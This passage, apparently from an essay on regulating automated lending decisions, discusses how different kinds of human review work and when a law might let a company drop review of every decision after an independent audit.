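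This doesn't apply equally to every kind of review. A reviewer who looks only at refusals can't take a loan away from someone the software approved, and one who checks a sample to find faults in the software doesn't need to change individual decisions. A law could also let a company stop reviewing every decision if an independent audit showed that its reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected. The company would still have to pay for the audit and repeat it whenever it changed the software.
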